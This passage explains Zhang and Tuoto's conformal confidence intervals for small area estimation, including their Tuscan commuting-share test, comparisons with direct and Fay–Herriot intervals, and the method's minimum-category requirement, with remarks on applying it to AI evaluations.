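Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, construct intervals without estimating A or the sampling variances. They fit a regression to a random half of the areas and use it to predict the rest. The interval for each predicted area is centred halfway between its direct estimate and its prediction. The interval's width equals one of the largest gaps between direct estimate and prediction among the other predicted areas.

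The coverage guarantee again holds only on average. Zhang and Tuoto give an example with three values, 1, 2 and 1,000. Intervals based on the other two gaps always include the first two values and never the third, so coverage averages two thirds but isn't two thirds for any single value. In the evaluation with 30 categories, the bad category's interval would typically run from about 4% to 8% and miss its true rate of 10%.

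They tested the method on the share of residents who commute in 164 municipalities in Tuscany, with an earlier census as the covariate. In simulations based on these data, the conformal intervals contained the true value 95% of the time on average, while coverage of the Fay–Herriot intervals ranged from 86% to 99%. The conformal intervals were narrower than the direct ones only when the covariate predicted the true values well. On the actual data, the conformal intervals averaged ±4.6 percentage points, compared with ±3.6 for the direct intervals and ±2.9 for the Fay–Herriot intervals.

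Conformal intervals have the clearest advantage when the sampling variances are wrong. When Zhang and Tuoto used the formula p(1 − p)/n, which ignores the survey's complex design, average coverage fell to about 64% for the direct intervals and to between 65% and 69% for the Fay–Herriot intervals. The conformal intervals don't use that formula, so they were unaffected. An AI evaluator who ran each prompt several times and treated the runs as independent would make a similar mistake.

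But the method needs many categories. If half of them are used to fit the regression, the highest coverage the method can guarantee with m categories is 1 − 2/m. That is 75% for eight categories and 93% for 30, and guaranteeing 95% requires at least 40.
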